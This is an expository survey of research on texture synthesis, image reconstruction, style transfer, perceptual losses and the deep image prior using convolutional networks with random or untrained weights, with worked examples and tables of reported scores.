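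In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) synthesized textures using VGG-19 trained to recognize objects. Synthesis failed when they gave the network random weights, and they concluded that learned filters were crucial. A year later, Gatys, Bethge and other colleagues generated convincing textures with a single layer of random filters.

### Matching Gram matrices

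The method builds on Béla Julesz's proposal that people perceive textures through local correlations between image features. Gatys and colleagues pass the exemplar through the network and record the feature maps at several layers. For each layer, they then compute the Gram matrix, whose entries are

Gᵢⱼ = Σₘ Fᵢₘ Fⱼₘ

where Fᵢₘ is the value of channel i at position m. They do the same for an image of random noise. The loss is the squared difference between the two sets of matrices, added up over the layers with a weight for each. An optimizer then changes the pixels of the noise image step by step to reduce the loss, while the weights stay fixed.

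Here are two feature maps with four positions each:

```
position       1   2   3   4
channel 1      2   0   1   0
channel 2      1   0   0   3
```

The entry for channel 1 with itself is 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, and for channel 2 it is 10. The entry for the two channels together is 2 × 1 = 2, because position 1 is the only place where both are active. If we move the columns into the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the channels become 1, 2, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 3, 0, and the sums are still 5, 10 and 2. But if we rearrange only channel 1, to 0, 1, 0, 2, and leave channel 2 in its original order, the joint entry rises to 6. The Gram matrix therefore describes which features occur together, and how strongly, but not where they occur. This suits textures, in which the exact position of each stone or brick does not matter.

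When Gatys and colleagues matched only the lowest layer of the trained network, the generated textures had little structure and resembled noise with the same spectrum as the original. The textures looked more natural as they added layers. When they matched all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

### One layer of random filters

In *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016), Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues used the same method with a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters followed by a rectifier, with no pooling. The standard filter is 11×11 pixels and covers three colour channels, so it has 363 weights, which they drew from a uniform distribution centred on zero. They tried the network with 363 and with 3,267 of these filters. A multi-scale version has 1,024 filters,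 128 at each of eight widths from 3 to 55 pixels.

To find out whether the choice of filter mattered, they also tried non-random filters in the same layer. Some were waves from the Fourier basis, and others were computed from ten million patches of ImageNet photographs by k-means clustering or principal component analysis. They compared the results by eye on three textures. More filters generally gave better textures, and random filters did at least as well as those computed from photographs. The multi-scale version clearly beat all the single-scale ones.

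On 20 textures, the multi-scale network often rivalled trained VGG-19 and sometimes outperformed it, especially on very regular patterns such as brick walls and grids. In *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?* (2017), the same group concluded that texture synthesis does not require depth, pooling or training on natural images.

They also tested the Gram matrices without generating images. They cut ten 300×300-pixel patches from each of ten textures and measured the distance between the Gram matrices of every pair of patches. A good description should give small distances within a texture and large ones between textures. Raw pixels showed no such difference. The random networks, with either single-scale or multi-scale filters, separated the textures about as well as trained VGG-19. With only ten textures, this is a fairly easy test, but it doesn't require judging whether a generated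 image looks right.

The comparison of generated images partly reflects how well the optimizer worked. For the grid textures, images from the multi-scale random network matched VGG-19's Gram matrices better than images optimized directly to match them. The optimizer evidently got stuck before finding the best match for VGG-19, which happens less often with a single layer. VGG-19's poor grid images therefore don't show that its statistics describe grids badly.

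The two networks also differ in their range of filter sizes. Snelgrove (2017), in *High-Resolution Multi-Scale Neural Texture Synthesis*, improved textures from the standard method by using a Gaussian pyramid, a set of progressively blurred and shrunken copies of the image. Some of the multi-scale random network's advantage may therefore come from its wide filters, and a fair comparison would use wide filters in the trained network too.

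### How small filters constrain large patterns

The 11-pixel filters reproduced structures much larger than 11 pixels, such as whole pebbles. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues attribute this partly to the overlap between neighbouring filter positions. A strip of black (1) and white (0) pixels shows how overlap can have this effect:

0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1

If we slide a three-pixel window along the strip, we see only 001, 010 and 100. Suppose a new strip may contain only these windows. After 001, the next window must begin with 01, so it has to be 010. After that comes 100, and then 001 again. The three-pixel windows therefore force the pattern to repeat however long the strip is.

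This breaks down when the plain stretches are longer than the window. These two strips, each of which continues by repeating, contain exactly the same three-pixel windows equally often:

```
1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

A three-pixel window cannot measure the gap between the black pixels, since it sees only white in the middle of a long gap. A five-pixel window can tell the strips apart, because it always contains one black pixel in the regular strip but sometimes two or none in the other. This is a likely reason why filters up to 55 pixels wide helped with walls and grids. (A Gram matrix contains products of filter responses rather than counts of windows, but with many rectified filters it also restricts which patches can occur.)

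### What the rectifier adds

In *On Random Weights for Texture Generation in One Layer CNNs*, Mongia, Kumar and colleagues (2016) analysed the one-layer method mathematically. They first removed the rectifier and let the filters wrap around the edges of the image. Each Gram entry is then a weighted sum of the exemplar's squared amplitudes at every frequency, and the filters set the weights. Each diagonal entry equals the response of the square-pooling unit in Saxe and colleagues' theorems.

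The phases don't appear in these sums, so the Gram matrix doesn't constrain them. With enough filters, the matrix fixes the amplitude at every frequency, so random and trained filters allow the same set of images. Generating a texture then means keeping the exemplar's amplitudes and choosing new phases at random. With fewer filters, random and trained filters impose different constraints and give different images.

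Random phases are adequate for some textures, but a sharp edge needs waves whose phases line up. The linear method is even weaker with small filters. Each Gram matrix entry for two unrectified 11×11 filters depends only on correlations between pixels at most ten steps apart in each direction. A greyscale image has 221 such correlations, so the Gram matrix contains only 221 independent numbers, however many filters the network has. In colour, 363 random filters capture all the information available to a linear layer with 11×11 filters. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues nevertheless got better textures with 3,267 filters, so the improvement must have come through the rectifier.

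Mongia and colleagues proved that the rectifier can make the constraints so tight that only the exemplar and its shifted copies have the exemplar's Gram matrix. The result is for one-dimensional signals and random filters of the same length as the signal, and it holds with probability approaching 1 as the number of filters grows.

The proof uses filters that give a positive response at only one position of the exemplar, so the rectifier sets all their other responses to zero. The Gram entry of such a filter with itself is then the square of a single response, and the entry for two such filters is positive only if they respond at the same position. Enough filters that respond at the same position give one linear equation per pixel, and these equations have a single solution. The Gram entries do not determine the position, so shifted copies also match.

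Filters of this kind are very rare. If positive and negative responses were equally likely and independent at each position, it would take about 10²⁸ random filters to get one for a signal of 100 pixels. The theorem shows that enough random filters will force a copy, but it doesn't show whether 1,024 are enough.

### Random filters in a deep network

Gatys et al. had failed to generate textures using VGG-19 with random weights. He et al. succeeded, although they used an image to select the weights. They matched the first convolutional layer in each of the network's first four blocks. Three layers were enough for high-quality textures, and the fourth improved them slightly. The results looked close to those of the trained network, which did slightly better on neatly arranged patterns.

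He and colleagues suspected that the earlier attempt had failed because the layers contributed to the loss on very different scales. They therefore weighted the layers in the loss so that each had about the same influence on the pixels. This correction matters because their random filter weights were small, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. In a layer with 64 input channels, such weights multiply the signal's variance by about 576 × 0.015² / 2, or 0.065. The first two layers that they matched are two such steps apart, and the loss depends on the square of the variance. Without the correction, the second layer would count roughly 50,000 times less than the first.

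Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suggest a related cause, that the optimizer may have stopped early because the loss was tiny. They multiplied their own loss by ten million to prevent this. Both explanations of the 2015 failure are conjectures, but the later successes show that learned filters are not crucial.

Network depth does not seem to help with regular patterns. A unit in the highest layer that He and colleagues matched spans 68 pixels, slightly more than the widest filter in the one-layer network. Yet the deep random network fell behind trained VGG-19 on regular patterns, while the shallow network produced its best results on them. The two groups used different exemplars, so this comparison is only suggestive.

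### Designed statistics

Long before these experiments, researchers generated textures from statistics they chose by hand. Portilla and Simoncelli's 2000 model divides an image into bands by scale and orientation, using a set of wavelet-like filters called a steerable pyramid. It then measures a fixed list of statistics, such as correlations between neighbouring responses and between the strengths of different bands, and repeatedly adjusts a noise image to match them. *Texture synthesis via projection onto multiscale, multilayer statistics* (2021) notes that a single layer of random filters at several scales closely parallels such wavelet models.

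Covariances between plain wavelet responses would have the same weakness as Gram matrices without a rectifier, because they also ignore phase. Wavelet models avoid this by including the modulus (magnitude) of each response, which the scattering transform also uses. Fine and coarse wavelets both respond strongly at a sharp edge, so the covariance between their moduli distinguishes an edge from noise with the same spectrum.

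DuTell, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *GramStatTexNet*, combine designed filters with the full Gram matrix. Their pyramid produces 240 channels, which differ in scale, orientation, colour and whether they record a wave or its strength. The products between all pairs of channels, plus nine simple colour statistics, give 28,929 numbers. They compared this model with earlier ones on 11 textures of 256×256 pixels, using their own port of the multi-scale random network:

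| Model | Statistics | DISTS | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portilla and Simoncelli | about 8,400 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| GramStatTexNet | 28,929 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Multi-scale random filters | 524,800 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Trained VGG-19 | about 852,000 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

DISTS and LPIPS measure the distance between two images in the features of trained networks, so lower values are better. Random filters score better than both designed models on these measures and about the same as trained VGG-19, even though both measures should favour VGG-19 because they rely on similar features. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching positions, and identical images score 1.

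The designed filters use one eighteenth as many statistics as the random ones and do almost as well. They also let researchers see which statistics matter. DuTell and colleagues tried keeping only the 1,758 statistics most like those in the classical model, which mainly compare channels that differ in one property. The resulting textures were barely recognizable. Most of the useful information was in products of channels that differ in several properties, such as a fine horizontal wave in one colour and the strength of a coarse vertical wave in another.

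They also trained a small network to rank the statistics by how well they tell textures apart. Matching the 5,000 highest-ranked statistics gave acceptable textures, but matching 5,000 chosen at random gave better ones. This fits the success of random filters. A few distinctive measurements may be enough to tell two textures apart, but generating a texture requires statistics that cover everything that could look wrong, and a random selection covers more of this than a specialized one.

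Newer methods are better than all of these models for practical purposes. DuTell and colleagues note that their textures are visibly less faithful than those from current diffusion models, which are trained to generate images by removing noise.

### New samples or copies

A texture model that copied the exemplar exactly would get perfect scores on DISTS and LPIPS without generating a new texture. Random filters may succeed partly by nearly copying the exemplar. The multi-scale network's Gram matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, while a 256×256 colour image has 196,608 pixel values. If enough of the entries are independent, they could determine the image almost completely. The same concern applies to trained VGG-19, which has even more Gram matrix entries.

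Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues acknowledge that their samples vary less than those from VGG-19. They aimed to maximize similarity to the exemplar and did not measure variety. They also mention, without showing results, that the method reconstructed the exemplar exactly in some deeper random networks. But three samples from the multi-scale network, each started from different noise, looked clearly different from one another. The optimizer does not usually reach a perfect match, and many images may come close to the exemplar's statistics even if only one matches them exactly.

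The SSIM scores give a rough check for copying. A new arrangement of the same texture should score low, because its elements are in different places. The random filters average 0.15, which is three times the VGG-19 average but far below the score of a copy. Much of that average comes from one polka-dot pattern, without which it falls to 0.10. The two averages imply that the polka dots alone scored between about 0.55 and 0.75. This could mean that the method nearly copied the exemplar, or that two regular grids of dots happened to line up. SSIM would also fail to detect a shifted copy, which the theorem of Mongia and colleagues allows.

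A better test would look for copied regions at any position. For each patch of the generated image, it would find the most similar patch of the exemplar and record the shift between them. Neighbouring patches in a copied region all have the same shift, while those in a new arrangement have matches scattered across the exemplar. The patches need to be larger than the texture's basic elements, since any two pictures of the same brick wall contain similar bricks. Strictly periodic patterns need separate treatment because many shifts fit them equally well.

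We can measure variety by generating several images from different noise, aligning each pair as well as possible, and averaging the distances between them. Distances between separate photographs of the same material provide a baseline. If the generated images are much closer together than the photographs, the model has lost variety, even if no generated image copies the exemplar.

The patch-similarity test also suggests when to stop the optimizer. Two real patches of gravel never have exactly the same Gram matrix. If a generated image matches the exemplar much more closely than another patch of the same gravel does, the optimizer is reproducing details specific to that photograph. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues therefore argue that a texture model should specify both which statistics to match and how large a mismatch still counts as the same texture.

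Some evidence suggests that good textures do not require copying. DuTell and colleagues got acceptable results for some textures with only 1,000 randomly chosen statistics from their designed pyramid, about one for every 200 pixel values, which is far too few to determine the image. A similar experiment with random filters would show whether they also work when their statistics cannot determine the exemplar. Until then, I think the experiments establish that training is unnecessary for making an image that looks like a given texture, but not that random filters are as good as trained ones at producing varied samples of it.

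### Comparisons with human perception

Most of the judgments above came from researchers looking at their own images. Two studies in 2026 compared texture representations with human judgments more systematically, but only in trained networks. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "braided". They computed Gram matrices at five layers of 12 trained convolutional networks, used these to group similar photographs into 47 clusters, and measured how much the clusters revealed about the human labels.

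A perfect match would give about 5.5 bits of information. The best result was about 2.7 bits, equivalent to narrowing the 47 classes down to about seven. Deeper layers usually did better. The networks' scores were unrelated to how well they predicted brain activity and behaviour in object recognition, although 12 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Gram matrices may still be a suitable basis for synthesis without this information, because a texture model has to distinguish textures that share a label, such as broad blue stripes and thin red ones. To show that Gram matrices misrepresent human perception, a study would need to find images that have matching Gram matrices but look different to people, or images that look the same but have different Gram matrices.

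In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) asked 51 people to pick the odd one out of three greyscale images shown for a fifth of a second. The images were original photographs, textures from the VGG-19 method, textures from Portilla and Simoncelli's model, or simple black-and-white patterns. People found the first three kinds hard to tell apart, but the black-and-white patterns stood out. So at a brief glance and without colour, even the designed statistics of Portilla and Simoncelli's older model produce fairly convincing textures.

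The researchers then checked whether people and the networks treated the same kinds of image as similar. Human accuracy correlated strongly with the results for three vision transformers (0.94 to 0.96), networks that can combine information from distant parts of an image in every layer. The correlation for VGG-19 was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Each correlation is based on only six pairs of image types, three of which include the black-and-white patterns, so a network's results could correlate strongly with human accuracy just because it separates these patterns from everything else.

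The comparison also used the networks' activations directly instead of Gram matrices. The researchers averaged the transformers' activations over positions, but they describe no such averaging for VGG-19. If its activations kept their positions, those for a photograph and a texture generated from it would correlate poorly because synthesis rearranges the image's content. Gram matrices sum over positions, which removes this difference, so the low correlation for VGG-19 is not evidence against them.

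## Reconstructing and restyling images with random-weight networks

If an optimizer matches the feature maps themselves instead of their Gram matrices, with every response in its own position, it should recover the original photograph and not a new sample of its texture. This procedure is called inversion. Given a photograph x₀ and a layer with feature maps F, it searches for the image x that minimizes

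‖F(x) − F(x₀)‖²

The weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes only the pixels of x, starting from noise.

He and colleagues inverted the same VGG-19 with Gaussian weights that they used for textures. They accurately recovered a photograph of a monkey from each of the 16 convolutional and five pooling layers, and its rough contours from the first two fully connected layers. They did this without the smoothness penalties that earlier work on a trained AlexNet had added to get clean pictures.

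Trained VGG-19 gave worse reconstructions than the random-weight network, especially from the higher layers. It rarely reproduced even the contours from the fifth pooling layer. For one layer in the fifth block, the random-weight network gave a better picture after 100 steps than the trained network did after 2,000, and running the trained network for another 2,000 steps made no difference.

### Whether selected weights are still untrained

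He and colleagues used the monkey photograph to choose each layer's weights from several random draws. Du (2020), in *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?*, calls this a very weak kind of layer-by-layer training. If they drew eight sets for each of the 19 layers, their choices would add at most 57 bits of information to a network with more than 100 million weights. Choosing which half of the weights to delete from a single 64-channel filter can add ten times as much.

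In a control experiment on a photograph of a girl, VGG-19 with purely random weights also had a lower reconstruction error than the trained network, so selecting the weights was not essential. Selection lowered the error further and made it less variable. The control used only one photograph, but it supports the claim that inversion works without fitting the weights.

### How a random layer preserves an image

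The first layer of VGG-19 turns the three colour values of each pixel into 64 responses. With zero-centred filters, about half of these are positive on average, and the rectifier passes them on unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Each positive response gives one linear equation in the pixel values, so there are about 32 equations for every three unknowns, which is more than enough to determine the image.

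Feature maps in later layers contain fewer values. He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, list the sizes for the similar VGG-16. A 227×227-pixel image has 154,587 values, while the feature maps have 3.3 million in the first block, 430,592 in the fourth and 115,200 in the fifth. Because the fifth block has fewer values than the image, it cannot preserve every possible image, although photographs are redundant enough to survive some compression.

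Inversion also requires different images to stay reasonably far apart. Random linear projections nearly preserve distances, and the rectifier changes this only moderately. If two patches, treated as lists of numbers, are at an angle θ, a formula from the 2017 work implies that their rectified responses to many random filters are at an angle θ′, where

cos θ′ = [(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ] / π

An angle of 10° becomes 9.8°, so similar patches stay about as distinct. An angle of 90° shrinks to 71°, and a second random layer of the same kind would shrink it to about 60°. Very different patches therefore become more alike with depth but do not become identical.

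### A theory that includes pooling

Pooling discards responses, so showing that the image survives it requires a different argument, which Gilbert and colleagues give for a single layer. They first remove the effect of the rectifier by assuming that filters come in pairs, w and −w. If w gives a response of −0.4, the rectifier sets it to 0, but −w gives 0.4, and subtracting the second output from the first recovers −0.4. They justify the assumption by noting that trained filters tend to come in such pairs.

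The main assumption is that the image is a sum of a few filter patterns, x = Wᵀz. Each row of W holds one filter at one position, and z lists how strongly each pattern is present. Most entries of z are zero, and each filter appears in at most one position. The layer computes Wx, and pooling keeps only the strongest response of each filter. Adding each filter's pattern at the position of its strongest response, scaled by that response, gives the reconstruction.

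This works well if the patterns barely overlap, which Gilbert and colleagues express as

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wᵀz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z of the permitted kind, with a small δ. They prove that Gaussian filters satisfy this condition with high probability if the filters are large and have many input channels relative to the number of patterns in the image. In slightly simplified form, the error of the reconstruction, as a fraction of ‖x‖, is then at most

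5δ/(1 − δ) × √((1 + δ)/(1 − δ))

For δ = 0.05, the error bound is 28%. When δ is above about 0.15, the bound exceeds 100%, the error of a blank image, so it guarantees nothing. On artificial signals that fitted the assumptions, the errors were mostly between 10% and 20%.

Photographs and real networks fit the assumptions less well. The same edge can appear in hundreds of places in a photograph, and real networks pool over small windows rather than the whole image. Gilbert and colleagues' test on photographs is also hard to interpret. They applied random filters to the activations of a trained VGG-16 and used a trained decoder to turn the results into images. The decoder also received the positions of the maxima from the pooling layers, and it produced rough object shapes even when the activations were pure noise. The theory makes it plausible that one random layer preserves an image, but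 it does not explain the reconstructions from 16 layers.

### What a good reconstruction shows

A trained network may reconstruct badly because it has discarded details that do not help with classification. For example, colour is of little help to a network that must give a red car and a blue car the same label. Alternatively, the details may still be present but hard for gradient descent to recover.

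In the 2017 experiments, He and colleagues partly separated these explanations by replacing the search with decoders, networks trained on ImageNet to turn feature maps back into images. They trained one decoder for random features and another for features from a trained classifier. With VGG-16, the random features gave lower errors, and the gap widened in deeper layers, so slow pixel-by-pixel optimization cannot be the whole explanation. But trained networks may not lose the details entirely, since Gilbert and colleagues cite work in which a decoder that knew the positions of the maxima inverted such networks almost fully. The advantage of random features also depends on the architecture, and it was very small at the third convolutional layer of AlexNet.

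In either case, reconstruction quality measures how much accessible detail a layer retains, not how much the network has learned. Raw pixels allow perfect reconstruction but are poor features for a linear classifier. Reconstructing a recognizable dog from a trained layer is therefore not evidence that the layer has learned anything about dogs.

He and colleagues also tried a decoder with random weights, so nothing was fitted. Contours were still visible in the output for the first three blocks, but the colours were lost. Their theorem explains why. In a version that averages the channels at the end, each output pixel approaches a constant times the square root of a weighted sum of the squared input pixels in its receptive field as the number of channels grows, so the output is a blurred map of brightness. With Gaussian filters and two layers, there is at least a 90% chance that the output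 is within 35° of this limit with 64 channels, and within 6° with 2,048. The picture survives because convolution keeps everything roughly in place, not because the random decoder reverses the encoder.

### Style transfer

Style transfer repaints one image, the content image, in the style of another, such as a photograph of a university in the style of a Van Gogh. The standard method minimizes

α × content loss + β × style loss

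In style transfer, the content loss is the inversion loss at a middle layer, and the style loss compares Gram matrices at several layers, as in texture synthesis. He and colleagues used their random VGG-19, still with the selected weights, and added a penalty for roughness. Judging by eye, they found the results on five paintings comparable to the trained network's, though the trained network gave slightly smoother lines.

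Du made a cleaner comparison by keeping the algorithm the same and changing only the weights. He started the search from the content image instead of noise. He found that he could then remove the content loss with no visible effect, because the search never moved far from its starting point. He left that loss out of the later experiments, so they test whether random features can represent style, but not whether they can represent content.

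Random weights worked almost as well as trained ones. Weights restricted to +0.1 and −0.1, with a constant of 0.5 added to every response, did as well as the best continuous distribution, which was uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Removing pooling made little difference, but removing the rectifier clearly changed the result. A single random layer applied to progressively blurred and shrunken copies of the image could also partly replace the deep network. But when Du rounded the trained weights to the same two values, the results were visibly better than with random signs, so the learned pattern of signs matters.

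Du concluded that uniform weights were better than Gaussian ones, but the difference may be due to the scale of the weights. In a layer with 64 input channels, his uniform weights multiply the signal's variance by about 0.96, which keeps it nearly constant. The two Gaussian distributions he shows multiply it by about 0.065 and 6.5.

### Why the architecture matters for style

How well random weights work depends on the network's architecture. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, used purely random weights, with no selection. VGG-19 transferred style well, but ResNet-50 failed. Removing ResNet's residual connections greatly improved its results, while adding such connections to a network resembling VGG ruined that network's results.

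Wang and colleagues attribute this to a few very large activations. After a rectifier, no value is negative, so a large value passed along a residual connection stays large unless the next layer produces a large negative number. Gram matrices then exaggerate the difference. A channel with activations of 10 has a diagonal entry 100 times as large as that of a channel with activations of 1, and the squared loss turns this into a factor of 10,000. As a result, the optimizer mostly reproduces the few dominant patterns and little of the rest of the style.

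The researchers evened out the activations by passing them through a softmax before computing the losses. With this change, they judged random ResNets to be about as good as trained ones. They also report that multiplying the activations by a small constant worked. That leaves the ratio between large and small values unchanged, so some of the problem may have been the overall size of the loss, as in the early failure with random textures.

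People on Amazon Mechanical Turk also judged which of two images more closely resembled the style image. With random weights, they chose the smoothed ResNet's image over the ordinary ResNet's 84.3% of the time, and over the ordinary VGG-19's 76.7% of the time. These ratings support smoothing as a remedy, but they are weaker support for the paper's broader suggestion that architecture matters more than learned weights, because the raters never compared a random network's image with a trained one's.

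### Random networks as perceptual losses

The same features can guide the training of another network. A denoising network usually learns by minimizing the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the clean image. When the noisy image doesn't determine the fine texture, the network minimizes its expected error by producing an average of the plausible textures, which looks blurred. A perceptual loss instead compares the features that a second network computes from the two images. According to *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023), the aim is to mimic human perception of similarity.

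Random networks are attractive for this purpose when the data look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet. *Untrained Perceptual Loss for image denoising of line-like structures in MR images* (2024) used them on three-dimensional scans of blood vessels. The denoised scans had an SSIM of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for a loss based on absolute pixel differences. But *RaFL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on the same kind of scans, and all the losses it compared scored about 0.96. For sharpening brain scans, a loss based on the untrained network did much worse than the pixel loss and added a lattice pattern absent from the original.

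Their own loss, also called RaFL, combines random convolutions, random waves applied to small patches, and randomly weighted wavelets. It draws new filters at every training step. They averaged the results over eight runs, and these are some of the scores for denoising smartphone photographs and brightening dark ones:

| Training loss | PSNR, denoising | LPIPS, denoising | PSNR, brightening | LPIPS, brightening |
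|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel differences | 39.64 | 0.248 | 21.16 | 0.306 |
| Random filters (RaFL) | 40.28 | 0.249 | 21.17 | 0.257 |
| Pixel differences + trained VGG-19 | 39.28 | 0.233 | 20.74 | 0.195 |

PSNR measures pixel accuracy, and higher is better. LPIPS measures similarity, calibrated against human judgments, and lower is better. Random filters gave the highest PSNR, but their lead over the pixel loss was negligible for brightening and, for denoising, smaller than the variation between runs. Their clearest gain was on satellite images, where PSNR was 1.5 points higher than with the pixel loss. Trained VGG-19 gave the best LPIPS scores. As in the texture comparison, LPIPS is biased towards trained features, but VGG-19 also had the best SSIM for brightening (0.829, compared with 0.804 for RaFL), and SSIM uses no trained network.

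Some of RaFL's benefit may have little to do with perception. Its random convolutions have no rectifier, so they respond only to the difference between the two images. Averaged over many Gaussian draws, the size of this response is proportional to the root-mean-square error in the patch, which makes RaFL equivalent to a pixel loss that treats neighbouring pixels as a group. When Wang and colleagues kept the same random filters for the whole run, the denoising score fell to 39.67, almost the same as with the ordinary pixel loss.

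Trained features should have the greatest advantage over random ones when two images look different but show the same kind of object. A random filter responds similarly to patches with similar pixels, so nothing in a random network brings a black dog closer to a white dog than to a black bag. Training on labels favors features that group the dogs together. In a possible example of this effect, *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (2016) reports that networks trained to restyle photographs while preserving the features of a trained VGG-16 kept people and animals more intact than the background. Repeating the experiment with a random VGG-16 would show whether this depends on what VGG-16 learned or on people and animals having stronger outlines.

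## The deep image prior: restoring an image with a network fitted to that image alone

A perceptual loss can improve a restoration network, but the network still needs many pairs of damaged and clean images for training. The deep image prior of Ulyanov and colleagues needs no such pairs. It fits a randomly initialized convolutional network to the damaged image and stops before the fit is complete, when the network's output should already resemble the clean image.

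### Many images fit the same observation

Most restoration problems have the form

y = A(x) + noise

where x is the unknown clean image, y is the observation, and A describes what the camera or scanner did to x. Mataev, Elad and Milanfar (2019), in *DeepRED*, list the usual cases. In denoising, A leaves the image as it is, and in deblurring it applies a blur. In inpainting it deletes pixels, and in super-resolution it blurs the image and discards most of the pixels. In tomography it adds up the density of an object along each X-ray.

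The observation rarely determines x. Suppose a row of three pixels, 0, 0.5 and 1, came from a row of six by averaging neighbouring pairs. All of these rows fit it perfectly:

```
0  0  0    1    1  1
0  0  0.5  0.5  1  1
0  0  1    0    1  1
```

A restoration method therefore needs a prior to choose among them. The classical approach adds a penalty R(x) to the error and minimizes

‖A(x) − y‖² + R(x)

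Total variation, a common penalty, adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. It is 1 for the first two rows and 3 for the last, so it penalises the zigzag more but doesn't distinguish the sharp edge from the two smaller steps. In photographs it favours uniform regions, which can make the result look like a cartoon.

Other priors restrict x to a set of plausible images. Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems*, distinguish two kinds that use neural networks. One uses a trained generator, which can restrict the answer to images that look like its training data, such as brain scans. The other uses an untrained network, whose prior is broad enough to suit natural images in general.

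### A network in place of the penalty

Ulyanov and colleagues drop the penalty and write the image as the output of a network, x = f(z; θ), where z is a fixed array of random numbers and θ stands for all the weights. They then minimize

‖A(f(z; θ)) − y‖²

by changing θ. The pixels change only as a consequence.

In inpainting, an optimizer that adjusted pixels directly would never change the missing ones, because the error does not depend on them. A weight, however, usually affects both known and missing pixels. For example, a toy network might have a single weight w that multiplies the fixed inputs 0.5 and 0.4 to produce two pixels. If the first pixel is observed to be 1, fitting it gives w = 2, which sets the missing second pixel to 0.8. This value depends partly on the random inputs, and in a real network too, different draws of z fill the same holes differently.

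For denoising, the procedure with the settings that Ulyanov and colleagues published is:

1. Draw z, which has the same width and height as the image and 32 channels of uniform noise between 0 and 0.1. Draw the network's starting weights at random.
2. Pass z through the network to get an image x. Before each pass, add a little fresh Gaussian noise to z.
3. Apply A to x and compute the squared error between the result and y.
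4. Take one step of gradient descent on all the weights. The optimizer, Adam, adapts the step size for each weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,800 rounds, then return the network's output.

For super-resolution by a factor of four, they used the same settings with 2,000 rounds.

The network has an hourglass shape. The first half shrinks the feature maps five times, halving their width and height each time, so a 512×512 input becomes 16×16. The second half enlarges the maps by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, and filters them at each size. The main path has 128 channels at every level. Skip connections carry another four channels from each level of the first half to the matching level of the second, bypassing the coarser levels.

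Even with random weights, such a network produces images with visible spatial structure. Ulyanov and colleagues compared the outputs of several designs and found that the size of the structures depended on the network's depth. Skip connections gave a mixture of sizes, as in natural images.

The default network has about two million weights, which start from new random values for each image. A 512×512 colour image contains only 786,432 values, so the network can reproduce almost any image, including one full of noise. The prior therefore depends on which images the network produces first during fitting.

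### Four images and four loss curves

Ulyanov and colleagues tested how quickly the network could reproduce four kinds of image: a photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the same photograph with its pixels randomly shuffled, and pure noise. In this experiment, A left the image unchanged, so the network only had to copy its target.

The error fell much faster for the photograph and the noisy photograph than for the shuffled pixels and pure noise. The shuffled image is the best control because it contains exactly the same pixel values as the photograph, so the slower drop in its error must come from how the pixels are arranged. Pure noise is a weaker control because its distribution of pixel values also differs from the photograph's.

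The experiment suggests that when a target combines a photograph with noise, the network will fit most of the photograph first. The curves don't show this directly, since they measure the distance to the noisy target, not to the clean photograph. In a second, more direct demonstration, the network fitted a cartoon with JPEG compression artifacts, such as halos and visible blocks. It had recovered most of the picture without the artifacts after 2,400 steps, but had reproduced them too after 50,000.

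### Scores against the methods of the time

Ulyanov and colleagues tested denoising on nine colour images. They added noise with a standard deviation of 25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which gives a PSNR of about 20 dB. A 3 dB increase means the mean squared error has halved.

| Method | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Deep image prior, output after 1,800 steps | 29.22 |
| Non-local means | 30.26 |
| Deep image prior, average of late outputs | 30.43 |
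| Deep image prior, the same averaged over two runs | 31.00 |
| CBM3D | 31.42 |

Non-local means and CBM3D, the colour version of BM3D, need no training either. Both combine similar patches within an image. The network's plain output scored lower than both. Averaging outputs across steps and runs raised its score by 1.8 dB, presumably because the remaining errors vary between outputs and some of them cancel.

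On a benchmark with real camera noise, the order reversed, with the deep image prior scoring 41.95 dB and CBM3D 30.13 dB. CBM3D needs the noise strength as an input, so a poor setting could explain part of this gap, but the deep image prior needs no model of the noise.

For super-resolution, Ulyanov and colleagues give scores for each of the 14 images in the collection Set14. The averages are:

| Method | Learned from a dataset? | 4× enlargement | 8× enlargement |
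|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the pixels with no prior | no | 24.93 | 22.57 |
| Bicubic interpolation | no | 26.05 | 23.10 |
| Total variation | no | 26.42 | 23.49 |
| Deep image prior | no | 27.00 | 24.15 |
| LapSRN | yes | 28.13 | 24.35 |
| SRResNet | yes | 28.53 | not given |

Bicubic interpolation, the standard way to enlarge a picture, computes each new pixel from a smooth curve through its neighbours. At 4× enlargement, the deep image prior beat it by about 1 dB overall. The gain was 2.6 dB on a presentation slide and 2.5 dB on a butterfly, but bicubic interpolation did slightly better on a baboon, a bridge and a face. The deep image prior trailed both trained networks at 4×, SRResNet by 1.5 dB and LapSRN by 1.1 dB. At 8×, LapSRN's lead shrank to 0.2 dB.

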